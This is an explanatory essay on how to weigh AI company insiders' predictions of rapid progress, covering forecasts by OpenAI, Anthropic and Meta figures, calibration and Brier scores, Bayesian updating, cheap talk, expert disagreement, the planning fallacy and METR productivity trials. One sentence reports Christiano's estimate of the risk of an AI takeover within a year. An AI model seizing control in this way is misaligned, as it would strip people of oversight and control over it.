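# How to judge AI builders' predictions of rapid progress

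## What are AI insiders predicting, and how could they be right or wrong?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable AI systems, and people who work there often predict that the technology will change very fast. Some expect AI systems to take over AI research within a couple of years. Some expect superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform the best humans in virtually every field. Insiders (people who work, or recently worked, at such a company) can see unreleased models and internal data, but many also stand to gain when others believe them.

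A listener therefore has to judge both whether the speaker believes the prediction and whether it is true. A prediction is sincere if the speaker believes it, whatever caused the belief, but sincere predictions are often wrong.

### The predictions as of late November 2026

*Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced two goals on a livestream in October 2025: an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 6 September, OpenAI said it had met the intern goal by its own measurements and reported "strong progress toward creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028". OpenAI defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would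 take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher would also set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI gave no probability, and its wording describes a target more than a forecast, though readers can easily take it as a forecast. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit that same week, wrote that the company had predicted it might be able to "fully automate AI research within 18 months" (Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, gave his own range as several months to several years). OpenAI's text makes a weaker claim, because it describes an automated researcher working under human supervision.

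In his 4 May essay *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, put the probability of AI research and development with no humans involved at about 60% by the end of 2028, and 30% for 2027. But he worded the event in two ways. At the start of the essay, it is a system that "could plausibly" build its own successor. Near the end, it is a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) that "is able to" train one. A company might own a system that fits the first description but never use it to build a successor, so two fair judges in January 2029 could disagree about whether Clark was right.

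Clark's two numbers also imply a probability for 2028 if the event hasn't happened by the end of 2027. If his 30% covers everything up to that point, and he learns nothing else, he should then give 2028 a probability of 0.30/0.70, or 43%. Reaching 2028 without the event would lower his forecast but not refute it. He says a complete miss would mean to him that the current way of building AI has some fundamental deficiency, which humans would have to invent a way past.

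Anthropic's corporate statement, *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, extends a trend in models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes to do it, that the model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, estimates it by running models on a set of tasks. In the statement, Marina Favaro and Clark gave horizons of about four minutes for a model from March 2024 and 12 hours for one from two years later, and said the horizon had recently been doubling roughly every four months. They wrote that if the trend holds, AI systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks.

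That prediction is less bold than it sounds. Going from 12 hours to 80, or two working weeks, takes about 2.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, the 80-hour mark falls in early 2027. At the older pace of seven months, it falls in autumn 2027, still inside the stated year. So the trend has to continue, but the prediction could come true without the recent speed-up. METR put one Anthropic model at "at least" 16 hours and placed that near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks, so somebody has to build much longer tests before anyone can tell whether the prediction came true.

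Insiders made bolder statements in November. Christiano told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that he saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if developers do not slow down. He was speaking as a private citizen, and he is an unusual insider, a board member who led alignment work at OpenAI years ago. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", according to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026). The day before, an Anthropic mathematician had claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, with help from the company's model Claude; mathematicians were still examining it. Wang thinks the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", and no longer intelligence, as Raj (2026) reports in *Superintelligence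 is arriving*. Neither news report includes a probability or deadline from him for superintelligence.

### Capability, research speed and impact

These predictions are of three kinds. Capability predictions are about what AI systems will be able to do, such as Anthropic's prediction about week-long tasks. Other predictions are about how much faster models will improve once AI does part of the research. Impact predictions are about what AI will change in jobs, firms, science or the economy. Wang made one when he said that AI would probably become the greatest contributor to progress in nearly every field.

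A person can be right about AI's capabilities and wrong about the speed of research because research has many steps and AI doesn't speed them all up equally. Favaro and Clark cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which states that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how fast the whole can go. Suppose AI makes 80% of a laboratory's work ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. The work then takes 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its former time, which makes it about 3.6 times faster overall. Even if the 80% took no time at all, the work would be only five times faster. Anthropic has already met a version of this problem, since its engineers now produce code faster than its reviewers can read it. OpenAI likewise warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with its measures of agent use and coding.

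Tracking research speed requires a measure of how fast models improve. A capability index combines results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is the usual example. It places models of different dates on one scale, so people can state progress in points per year. OpenAI's in-house version shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's 14 a year since late 2024, according to a Russian-language report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, so the gap between them is weak evidence that research has sped up. The gap is also far smaller than the growth in the amount of code engineers produce.

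The step from research speed to impact is even longer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the policy research organisation RAND, treats technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society as separate targets. It cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The report notes that the wording of a question can move such answers by ten or fifteen years, which is too little to explain most of the 69-year gap. Anthropic's writers make a similar point about their own technology: however intelligent an AI is, it can't show what a drug does over decades of use until those decades have passed.

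Christiano's two predictions could likewise have different outcomes. He gave superintelligence a one-in-three chance and put the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year at closer to 10% than 1%. Superintelligence could arrive on his schedule without a takeover ever happening.

Even a forecast about capability alone may combine several predictions. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines an older Anthropic forecast, now nearly due, of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most valuable work at human level or above). The forecast's definition requires skill beyond the most capable humans, independent work on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and enough computing power to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Anthropic could be right about week-long tasks in 2027 and still be wrong about AGI, because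 those tasks are only one of the requirements.

### Four explanations

An insider who predicts rapid progress may be right. People who see unreleased models in use may notice a real trend before others do.

It may instead be an honest misjudgement. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) reports that top researchers in industry tell him AI will be better than them at their jobs within a few years. He thinks they say this because they are watching a massive acceleration in the models' engineering skills. He agrees that models will become superhuman at engineering large computing clusters and that this will make experiments much easier to run, but he doubts that it will make the models different in nature. If he is right, these researchers have extrapolated from the part of their work that sped up most.

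Clark has a good but incomplete answer to this. He grants that AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas, but argues that the field mostly advances by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that ideas as important as the transformer (the design behind current language models) are rare. On that view, automating research mostly requires automating engineering. The two men disagree about how much AI progress depends on ideas that engineering skill does not supply, and either could be honestly mistaken. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so some of them must be wrong.

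A forecast can also be sincere but shaped by self-interest. Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning when a person reaches a belief partly because it is welcome or useful, usually without noticing. For example, an engineer with shares in their company might accept an encouraging benchmark result at once but look for flaws in a discouraging one, and still believe the resulting forecast.

Last, the speaker may knowingly overstate, for example by saying 60% in public while privately believing 20%. Showing this requires evidence of the private estimate, and a mismatch between words and conduct falls well short of that. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, complains that Christiano's seat on OpenAI's board undermines his warnings, but does not accuse him of saying things he disbelieves. Christiano says he joined to reduce the risk. An ambitious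 target is not in itself a lie either. If OpenAI's managers think they have an even chance of meeting their March 2028 goal, they can announce it in good faith, provided they don't present it as the likely outcome.

The four explanations overlap, because "the forecast is right" is a statement about the world and the other three are partly about the speaker. An engineer whose shares have coloured his judgement may still name the correct year. So may a salesman who exaggerates what he believes and then finds that events have caught up with him. Motive and truth are independent in this sense: no fact about why a person made a forecast changes what the machines will be able to do in 2028. (Motive does affect how far a listener should move on the speaker's word alone, which is a question of likelihood ratios, or how much more probable the statement is if one explanation holds than if another does.)

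Clark and Patel illustrate this. Clark has a stake in Anthropic, but he built his argument mainly on published papers, benchmarks and released products, which readers can check without trusting him. Patel works outside the AI companies. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. By 13 November he expected it no later than 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. As a podcast host he gains from attention, but he had no AI company's prospects to defend on either occasion, and at least one of these forecasts must still be wrong.

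### Calibration, and the trouble with a single event

If a person has made enough forecasts, observers can judge the person's record without considering motive. One measure is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, a forecaster who gives 60% to each of ten events is perfectly calibrated on those events if six of them happen.

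The Brier score puts a number on a record. For each forecast, take the gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the gap, then average over all N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Zero is perfect and lower is better. Take the same ten events, six of which happen, and three forecasters:

- Ana says 60% every time. Her score is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36)/10 = 0.24.
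- Ben says 90% every time. His score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81)/10 = 0.33.
- Chloe says 90% for the six events that happen and 10% for the four that don't. Her score is 0.01.

Someone who answered 50% to everything would have a Brier score of 0.25. Ben does worse, even though most of the events he expected happened, because the score penalizes confident misses heavily. Ana is perfectly calibrated but scores only slightly better than 0.25 because she gives every event the same probability. The Brier score improves with both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

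Clark gives a 60% chance that a frontier model can train its successor by the end of 2028. Under this scoring rule, he scores 0.16 if that happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. A sceptic who had said 10% would score 0.81 or 0.01. The result would favour one of them over the other, but it could not show that either is calibrated, because calibration depends on how often events happen across many forecasts. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 60% expects four in ten such events not to happen. Even ten events would be a small sample. If each has a 60% chance and they are independent, four or fewer will happen about one time in six, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster will look overconfident. Clark's figure for 2027 adds little as a second test, because it concerns the same event a year earlier.

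Some current predictions may never be scored. Christiano's one-in-three estimate applies only if developers do not slow down, so a serious slowdown would void it. Wang's statement sets no date by which it could be judged wrong. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses. They suggest investing in, among other things, forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, which resolve soon enough and in large enough numbers to build a track record.

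## How much should an interested expert's word count?

Few insiders have enough resolved forecasts to score, so a listener usually has to decide how much weight to give a new prediction on its own. Bayes' rule gives a way to do this. The listener assigns each possible explanation for the prediction a prior probability, which is how likely it seemed beforehand, and multiplies it by a likelihood, which is the probability of hearing that prediction if the explanation is true. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the updated probabilities.

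For any two explanations A and B, the rule reduces to one line:

new odds of A over B = old odds of A over B × P(evidence if A) / P(evidence if B)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, however dramatic the evidence sounds.

### A worked example

Suppose an executive announces that AI will take over AI research within two years. The executive may be right, sincerely wrong (through honest misjudgement or motivated reasoning), or knowingly exaggerating. The example leaves out executives who exaggerate but turn out to be right by luck, so that the three cases don't overlap. Say the prior probabilities are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, respectively. All the numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

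If an executive believes the prediction, they will probably announce it whether or not it is true, so the likelihood of an announcement is 0.90 in both sincere cases. An exaggerator has slightly more reason to speak up, so the likelihood there is 0.95. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 gives 0.27, 0.36 and 0.285, which add up to 0.915. Dividing each by that total gives updated probabilities of about 0.30, 0.39 and 0.31, so the listener has learned almost nothing from the announcement.

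Suppose the executive also does something that would be expensive if the forecast were false, such as turning down a large sum of money because of it, and that a believer does this with probability 0.6 and an exaggerator with probability 0.1. The probability that the executive is knowingly overstating falls to about 0.07. But the odds of "right" against "sincerely wrong" are still 3 to 4, because people who sincerely believe a forecast are equally likely to act on it this way whether they are correct or mistaken.

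In an independent audit, outside evaluators examine the company's evidence. They confirm a true claim with probability 0.7 and a false one with probability 0.2, whatever the executive believes. If they confirm the claim and the listener has not seen the executive take a costly action, the probability that the executive is right rises to about 0.59.

| What the listener has seen | Right | Sincerely wrong | Knowingly overstated |
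|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Prediction | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Prediction and costly action | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Prediction and audit | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The audit's value depends heavily on how often auditors confirm false claims. If they confirmed half of them instead of one in five, the figure of 0.59 would drop to 0.37. Auditors can also check a company's present data much more easily than a forecast about 2028, so a real audit may confirm only the starting point of a prediction.

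### Cheap talk

The announcement changed the listener's belief so little because all three kinds of executive would have made it. Economists call a message cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by sending it and the listener can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows more than the receiver and has somewhat different preferences. In equilibrium, the sender divides the possible states of the world into ranges and reveals only which range the truth falls in. Under some further assumptions, messages become more informative as the two parties' preferences get closer.

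In a simple version, which uses the preferences in a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, the true pace of AI progress is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The listener wants an accurate estimate, while the insider wants the listener's estimate to be 0.1 too high. Each one's loss is the square of the estimate's distance from their target. At most two messages can then carry information: "slow", for any pace below 0.3, and "fast", for any pace above it. The listener guesses the middle of the range each message describes, which is 0.15 for "slow" and 0.65 for "fast".

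The boundary is at 0.3 because an insider has no preference there between saying "slow" and saying "fast". If the true pace is 0.3, the insider wants an estimate of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both 0.15 and 0.65, the estimates that follow "slow" and "fast". At any lower pace the insider prefers to say "slow", and at any higher pace "fast". If the bias is b instead of 0.1, the boundary is at 1/2 − 2b. Once b reaches 0.25, the insider says "fast" whatever the true pace is, so the message carries no information.

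Even with the smaller bias, hearing "slow" changes the listener's estimate much more than hearing "fast" does. From a starting estimate of 0.5, "fast" raises it by 0.15 and "slow" lowers it by 0.35.

Some insiders may want listeners to expect the fastest possible progress whatever the truth is. The MIT lecture covers senders like this, whose preferences don't depend on the facts. They must be indifferent between all the messages they ever send, because if saying "fast" raised a listener's estimate of progress even slightly, they would say it every time, and a sensible listener would then stop responding to it.

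Actual predictions usually aren't pure cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure, where verifiable disclosure means that speakers can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Clark's 60% by the end of 2028 is between the two, because he will lose some reputation if the date passes without the event. Wang's undated "Superintelligence is arriving" is much closer to cheap talk. A company's published result is close to verifiable disclosure if others can reproduce it, and the listener should then mainly worry about which results the company withheld.

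### Statements against interest

The unequal effect of "slow" and "fast" predictions explains why people give special weight to statements against interest, which harm the person who makes them. Suppose an executive would call a new model disappointing 30% of the time if it was, but only 2% of the time if it wasn't. The statement then has a likelihood ratio of 15. But like the costly action, it is mostly evidence of sincerity, and a sincere executive can still be too pessimistic.

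The listener also has to identify the speaker's interests correctly. In late 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of scaling (improving models by making them larger and training them on more data), told Reuters that "The 2010s were the age of scaling" and that everyone was now looking for the next thing. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, three computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out in their December 2024 essay *Is AI progress slowing down?* that Sutskever had since left OpenAI to run a startup, Safe Superintelligence, with much less capital than its rivals. He now had to persuade investors that a company could compete without the largest budget. His apparently reluctant admission therefore suited his new company, as his earlier enthusiasm had suited OpenAI when it needed to raise money.

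### When motive matters

Concluding that an executive's forecast is false because the executive owns shares is an example of the genetic fallacy, which means accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Selling the shares would not change whether the forecast is true, so owning them cannot make it false.

When a listener relies on a speaker's word, the speaker's motive matters because it affects how likely they were to say the same thing if it were false. An executive's shares in an AI company can therefore bring the likelihood ratio of their prediction close to 1, which makes it weak evidence. The shares can't normally push the ratio below 1, which would make the prediction evidence against rapid progress. A listener who discounts the executive's word completely should return to the probability they held before hearing it, which may be quite high if they already expected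 rapid progress.

If the executive also gives an argument, the listener can check it without knowing anything about the shares. The financial interest then matters mainly because the executive chose which evidence to present and may have left out evidence that weakens the argument.

A study of published reports on new cancer drugs, cited in Goldman's *Experts* (2001), shows how much conclusions can differ with funding. Reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for reports with pharmaceutical sponsors. Company-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions so rarely that reading another without one should change a doctor's mind very little. The gap doesn't show that the companies' reports were wrong, because companies may have paid mainly for studies of drugs that already looked good.

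Critics of the AI industry have interests too. The essay by Narayanan and his co-authors appeared under a notice inviting readers to order *AI Snake Oil*, a book about separating genuine advances from hype. That is a good reason to check the essay's evidence, but not to think its conclusions are false.

### Goldman's tests for a novice

The philosopher Goldman asked what a novice can do when two experts disagree and the novice can't judge the subject directly. He listed five possible sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

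An expert's arguments are of limited help to a novice, because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice has no way to find out whether they are true. A claim about an unreleased model is esoteric for almost everyone. Clark's argument is easier to check because it uses public sources. Even when novices can't check the premises, they can watch the debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns against giving much weight to quick, smooth answers, because coaching can produce them, and this warning applies well to executives who often give interviews.

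He sees credentials as a form of agreement. A university that awards a degree certifies that the candidate has mastered the methods and facts its own experts accept. An AI researcher's doctorate is therefore good evidence that the person can train a model, but the examiners never tested whether the person could predict the industry five years ahead.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. His example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130. Ordinary people can't evaluate it now, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe can check it by looking up. An expert who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some knowledge that the novice lacks. The inference is stronger when the question has many possible answers, because lucky guesses are rarer. A prediction that gives a task, a success rate and a month is much harder to get right by luck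 than "AI will improve quickly."

Goldman calls his own conclusion "decidedly mixed", and later philosophers have been harsher. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, from 2024, agrees that novices have little chance of settling a technical question for themselves, but proposes giving up on the problem he tried to solve. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, attacks the assumption that expert opinion deserves trust. He cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases. His argument applies directly to forecasts, which are judgements under uncertainty, but much less to an engineer's report that a model completed a particular task last week.

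### The case against deferring to insiders

Narayanan and his co-authors reached a similar conclusion about AI. For more than a year after GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, industry leaders assured the public that scaling would keep working. Then three news reports revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models, and the leaders quickly began talking instead about inference scaling, which means using more computation when a model answers a question. Narayanan and his co-authors take this reversal as a sign that insiders had been guessing like everyone else.

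One reason to defer to insiders is that they have proprietary information, such as the performance of unreleased models. But many companies were close to the state of the art in 2024, and some released their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), research and data. Narayanan and colleagues therefore estimate that insiders have an advantage of "at most a few months", which is minor in a three-year forecast. They add that the whistleblowers who came forward were relying mostly on the same speculation as outsiders. A footnote limits this claim to the safety of the models themselves, since whistleblowers did reveal new facts about OpenAI's safety processes.

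They give even less weight to technical skill, because they think academia has just as much AI expertise as industry and that extending a trend line doesn't take much of it anyway. Whether scaling continues depends partly on whether it makes business sense, and the spread of self-driving cars depends partly on how far people tolerate experiments on public roads. Engineers have no special insight into either, and focusing on the technical side may make them overconfident. Given insiders' commercial incentive as well, and what they regard as a poor record of past predictions, they see more reasons to discount insiders' forecasts than to defer to them.

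The argument is strongest for predictions about impact, as the essay itself says. Business and social factors matter much less to whether a model can do a given task next spring, and the person running the tests has an obvious advantage in predicting that.

The reversal on scaling also complicates the essay's case. If three companies had privately run into trouble while the public still believed scaling was going smoothly, people at those companies knew something important that outsiders did not, and they didn't share it in their public statements. This is good evidence against taking insiders at their word, but also evidence that they have useful private knowledge.

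### How far ahead can insiders see?

Unreleased models are the obvious source of that knowledge. The Princeton essay came out on 18 December 2024. *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* recounts that two days later OpenAI announced its o3 model, which made striking gains on some extremely difficult technical benchmarks. OpenAI staff presumably had most or all of those results while outsiders were still debating whether progress had stalled.

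Yet o3 is poor evidence that insiders can predict far ahead. It was a reasoning model, the type that benefits from inference scaling. Narayanan and his co-authors had already written that inference scaling could bring rapid improvements in the short term, and that it was premature to declare model scaling dead. They didn't have OpenAI's numbers, but the o3 announcement was consistent with their general expectation.

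Seeing new models early helps an insider more with short forecasts than with long ones. If models' time horizons double every four months and an insider sees each new model four months before the public does, the insider is one doubling ahead. That is one of the three doublings in a one-year forecast, but only one of the nine in a three-year forecast.

Private data on the rate of progress could be worth much more. Over three years, doubling every four months multiplies the horizon by 512, while doubling every seven months multiplies it by about 35. An insider who could tell which rate was right would have a large advantage, especially in longer forecasts. Companies have relevant data, such as how quickly their experiments now run and how much of the work AI does (METR's audit of Anthropic examined some of these data). But data from the past year can't show that the rate will last for three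 more. An insider needs a theory of what drives progress to support that claim, and outsiders can examine the theory as well as insiders can.

Insiders also get evidence from daily use, since someone who hands real work to a model every day will notice failures and successes that no benchmark records. Much of this evidence isn't private, though, because people outside the companies also use the released models all day. Only insiders have experience with the unreleased models and with using AI for AI research. Lambert suspects that using AI for this research has misled them.

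Insiders therefore deserve the most extra weight on what models will be able to do over the next few months, perhaps a year. Their advantage shrinks after that, and it was never large for predictions about jobs or economic growth. The estimate that insiders are a few months ahead of the public dates from 2024 and depends on rivals staying close and companies releasing their best models promptly. The longer a company keeps its strongest model to itself, the further ahead its staff will see compared with the public.

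### When many insiders agree

A listener who distrusts one insider may still be impressed by ten. Goldman shows when that is reasonable. Let H be the hypothesis that progress will be rapid, and suppose that experts X and Y both believe it. The likelihood ratio for the two beliefs together is:

P(X believes H if H is true) / P(X believes H if H is false) × P(Y agrees with X if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X if H is false)

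If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the last fraction are 1, and Y's agreement adds no further evidence for H. The same is true if Y agrees with X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether H is true or false, because the fraction is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

The weight of several insiders' agreement can depend heavily on whether they reached their views independently. If ten insiders make independent statements, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, the joint ratio is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which would raise a prior probability of 0.30 to more than 0.99. Suppose the first statement still has a ratio of 2, but each later insider goes along with the earlier ones 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 80% of the time if it is false. The joint ratio is then only about 5.8, which raises the same prior to 0.71.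 If the other nine just repeat the first, the prior rises to 0.46.

Insiders' opinions are likely to be correlated, because colleagues look at the same internal tests, discuss them with each other and share a view of what counts as progress. Their agreement still has some value, since ten people are less likely than one to misread a graph, but it doesn't protect against misleading data.

The correlation may even begin before anyone is hired. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs the AI: Futures and Responsibility programme at Cambridge, suggested that the gulf between academics and industry leaders may simply reflect people's attitudes when they choose a career (Fortune, March 2025). This effect could be strong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 young researchers expect AI to transform the world soon, and half of them join AI companies, along with a tenth of the other 800. Then 56% of the 180 recruits expect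 a transformation, compared with 12% of the researchers who stayed outside, even though nobody has seen any private data or changed their mind.

But insiders don't all agree. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, thought the AI agents of 2025 were still far from reliable. He argued that public demonstrations and benchmark competitions tend to reward narrow optimizations and leave harder problems, such as long-horizon planning, unsolved. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been one of the industry's most optimistic forecasters, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has usually been in between.

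This disagreement shows that a career in the industry does not determine what a person will say about its future, so an insider's optimism carries at least some information. It also limits how reliable insiders can be as a group, because people with comparable expertise and access have made forecasts that can't all come true. Listeners can't settle the matter by counting how many insiders hold each view, because, as Goldman notes, a smaller group may deserve more weight than a larger one if its members are more reliable and reached their views more independently.

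### The certainty trough

Confidence is a poor guide to who knows most. MacKenzie, a sociologist who had studied the guidance of nuclear missiles, argued in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) that people's confidence in a technology does not simply increase with how closely they know it.

*Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a post by a university reading group, explains the pattern in the missile case. The people who produced the knowledge about missile accuracy were often less sure of it than the people who relied on it second-hand. Those who felt alienated from missiles, including supporters of bomber aircraft such as the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater, were the most doubtful. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work therefore starts at a moderate height, dips for the committed users (the trough) and climbs steeply for the opponents.

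In an AI company, the researchers who train and test models would be the producers. Executives, sales staff and investors mostly hear about the results second-hand, so they would be in the trough, where uncertainty is lowest. Critics from rival schools of research would be on the far slope, where uncertainty rises again. If the pattern holds, an executive will tend to sound surer of a forecast than the researchers whose results it depends on, and the researchers' estimates will be the better guide.

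There are good reasons not to apply MacKenzie's chart mechanically. The reading group objected that its horizontal axis mixes closeness to the laboratory with politics. Goldwater, for example, was far from it, but he was also running for president. In addition, MacKenzie studied confidence in an existing technology, which is different from confidence about how fast it will improve.

Lahsen raises a more serious problem, based on observing climate modellers and interviewing them and the atmospheric scientists they worked with. She found it hard to separate producers of knowledge from users, because several groups helped produce the models. The modellers were also sometimes worse than some users at identifying their own models' shortcomings. AI companies have the same mixture of roles. An engineer who builds one component of a model uses the rest much as a customer does, and may know about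 the training data first-hand but take the company's forecast for 2028 on trust.

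## How do sincere experts misjudge progress in their own field?

People who gain nothing from a forecast still get it wrong, and colleagues often err in the same direction. Several ordinary mistakes could lead a sincere AI researcher to expect progress too soon, and a few could lead them to expect it too late.

### The planning fallacy

In 1957 the planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to open it in early 1963 for $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this kind of error the planning fallacy in 1979. People confidently expect their own project to go to plan even though they know most similar projects have run late. According to *Backward planning*, researchers have since documented the tendency to underestimate completion times for many personal, academic and work tasks.

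Kahneman and Tversky distinguished two ways of predicting how long a project will take. Someone who takes the inside view works through the project's steps and adds up the time they should need. Someone who takes the outside view asks how long similar projects took. The inside view tends to give dates that are too early because a plan contains only the steps and problems the planner has thought of.

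Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students nearing the end of their honours theses to predict when they would finish. The students' best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5. (Both averages exclude four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later.) Fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Those dates were an average of 48.6 days away, and fewer than half of the students met even those.

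In another experiment, students predicted when they would finish tasks planned for the coming week. They were 74% certain, on average, of meeting their dates for academic work, but met only 37% of them. Students who were told that the purpose was to check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the rest, so a wish to look good probably doesn't explain the result.

When Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task, 71% of the thoughts were about plans for the task, 3% were about possible obstacles, and 1% were about past problems. Most students could recall an earlier failure when asked, but they blamed it on more temporary and specific causes than they gave for a friend's failure. An AI researcher can likewise blame a missed date on a late delivery of chips or a fault in one training run. Each explanation may be true, but the next delay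 will probably have a different cause.

The planning fallacy applies best to predictions about one's own work, such as OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher by March 2028. When OpenAI restated that goal in September 2026, it gave itself about 18 months. If the work overran in the same proportion as the theses, it would finish around March 2029, and if it overran like the opera house, around September 2030. There is no particular reason to expect either ratio to fit AI research, but both suggest that an ordinary planning error would delay the result by a few years at most. Someone who thinks the goal is decades away needs a different argument, for example that this is the kind of project that never gets finished.

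Students who predicted later dates also tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. By analogy, an insider who says that AI will automate one job before another may deserve more trust on the order than on the dates.

### Misjudging one's own speed

Researchers also judge progress by how much faster they seem to work. In early 2025, one group of programmers misjudged whether AI made them faster or slower. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then chose at random, with even odds, whether they could use AI on each one. When allowed AI, most used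 the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%. Tasks actually took them 19% longer when they could use AI.

Outside experts did worse. Becker and colleagues described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists and offered them money for accurate forecasts. The economists predicted a 39% time saving and the machine-learning specialists 38%. Some of the specialists worked at leading AI companies and so had a stake in AI's success, but the economists, mostly academics and PhD students, made almost the same mistake.

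One likely reason is that nobody does the same task twice, so a developer who fixes a bug with AI never finds out how long it would have taken by hand. The developers did observe how long their tasks took, and they predicted this reasonably well. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI.

This result comes from 16 people using now-outdated tools on large, mature projects that they knew extremely well. The confidence interval for the extra time they took ran from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from the result, and said that better models might soon speed up developers even in that setting.

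METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In the results METR (2026) published in February, AI cut the time by an estimated 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the original developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so on their own the data are compatible with no effect.

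METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nonetheless concludes that recent models cause "material acceleration", based partly on the measured times and partly on what developers told METR and the likely direction of the bias.

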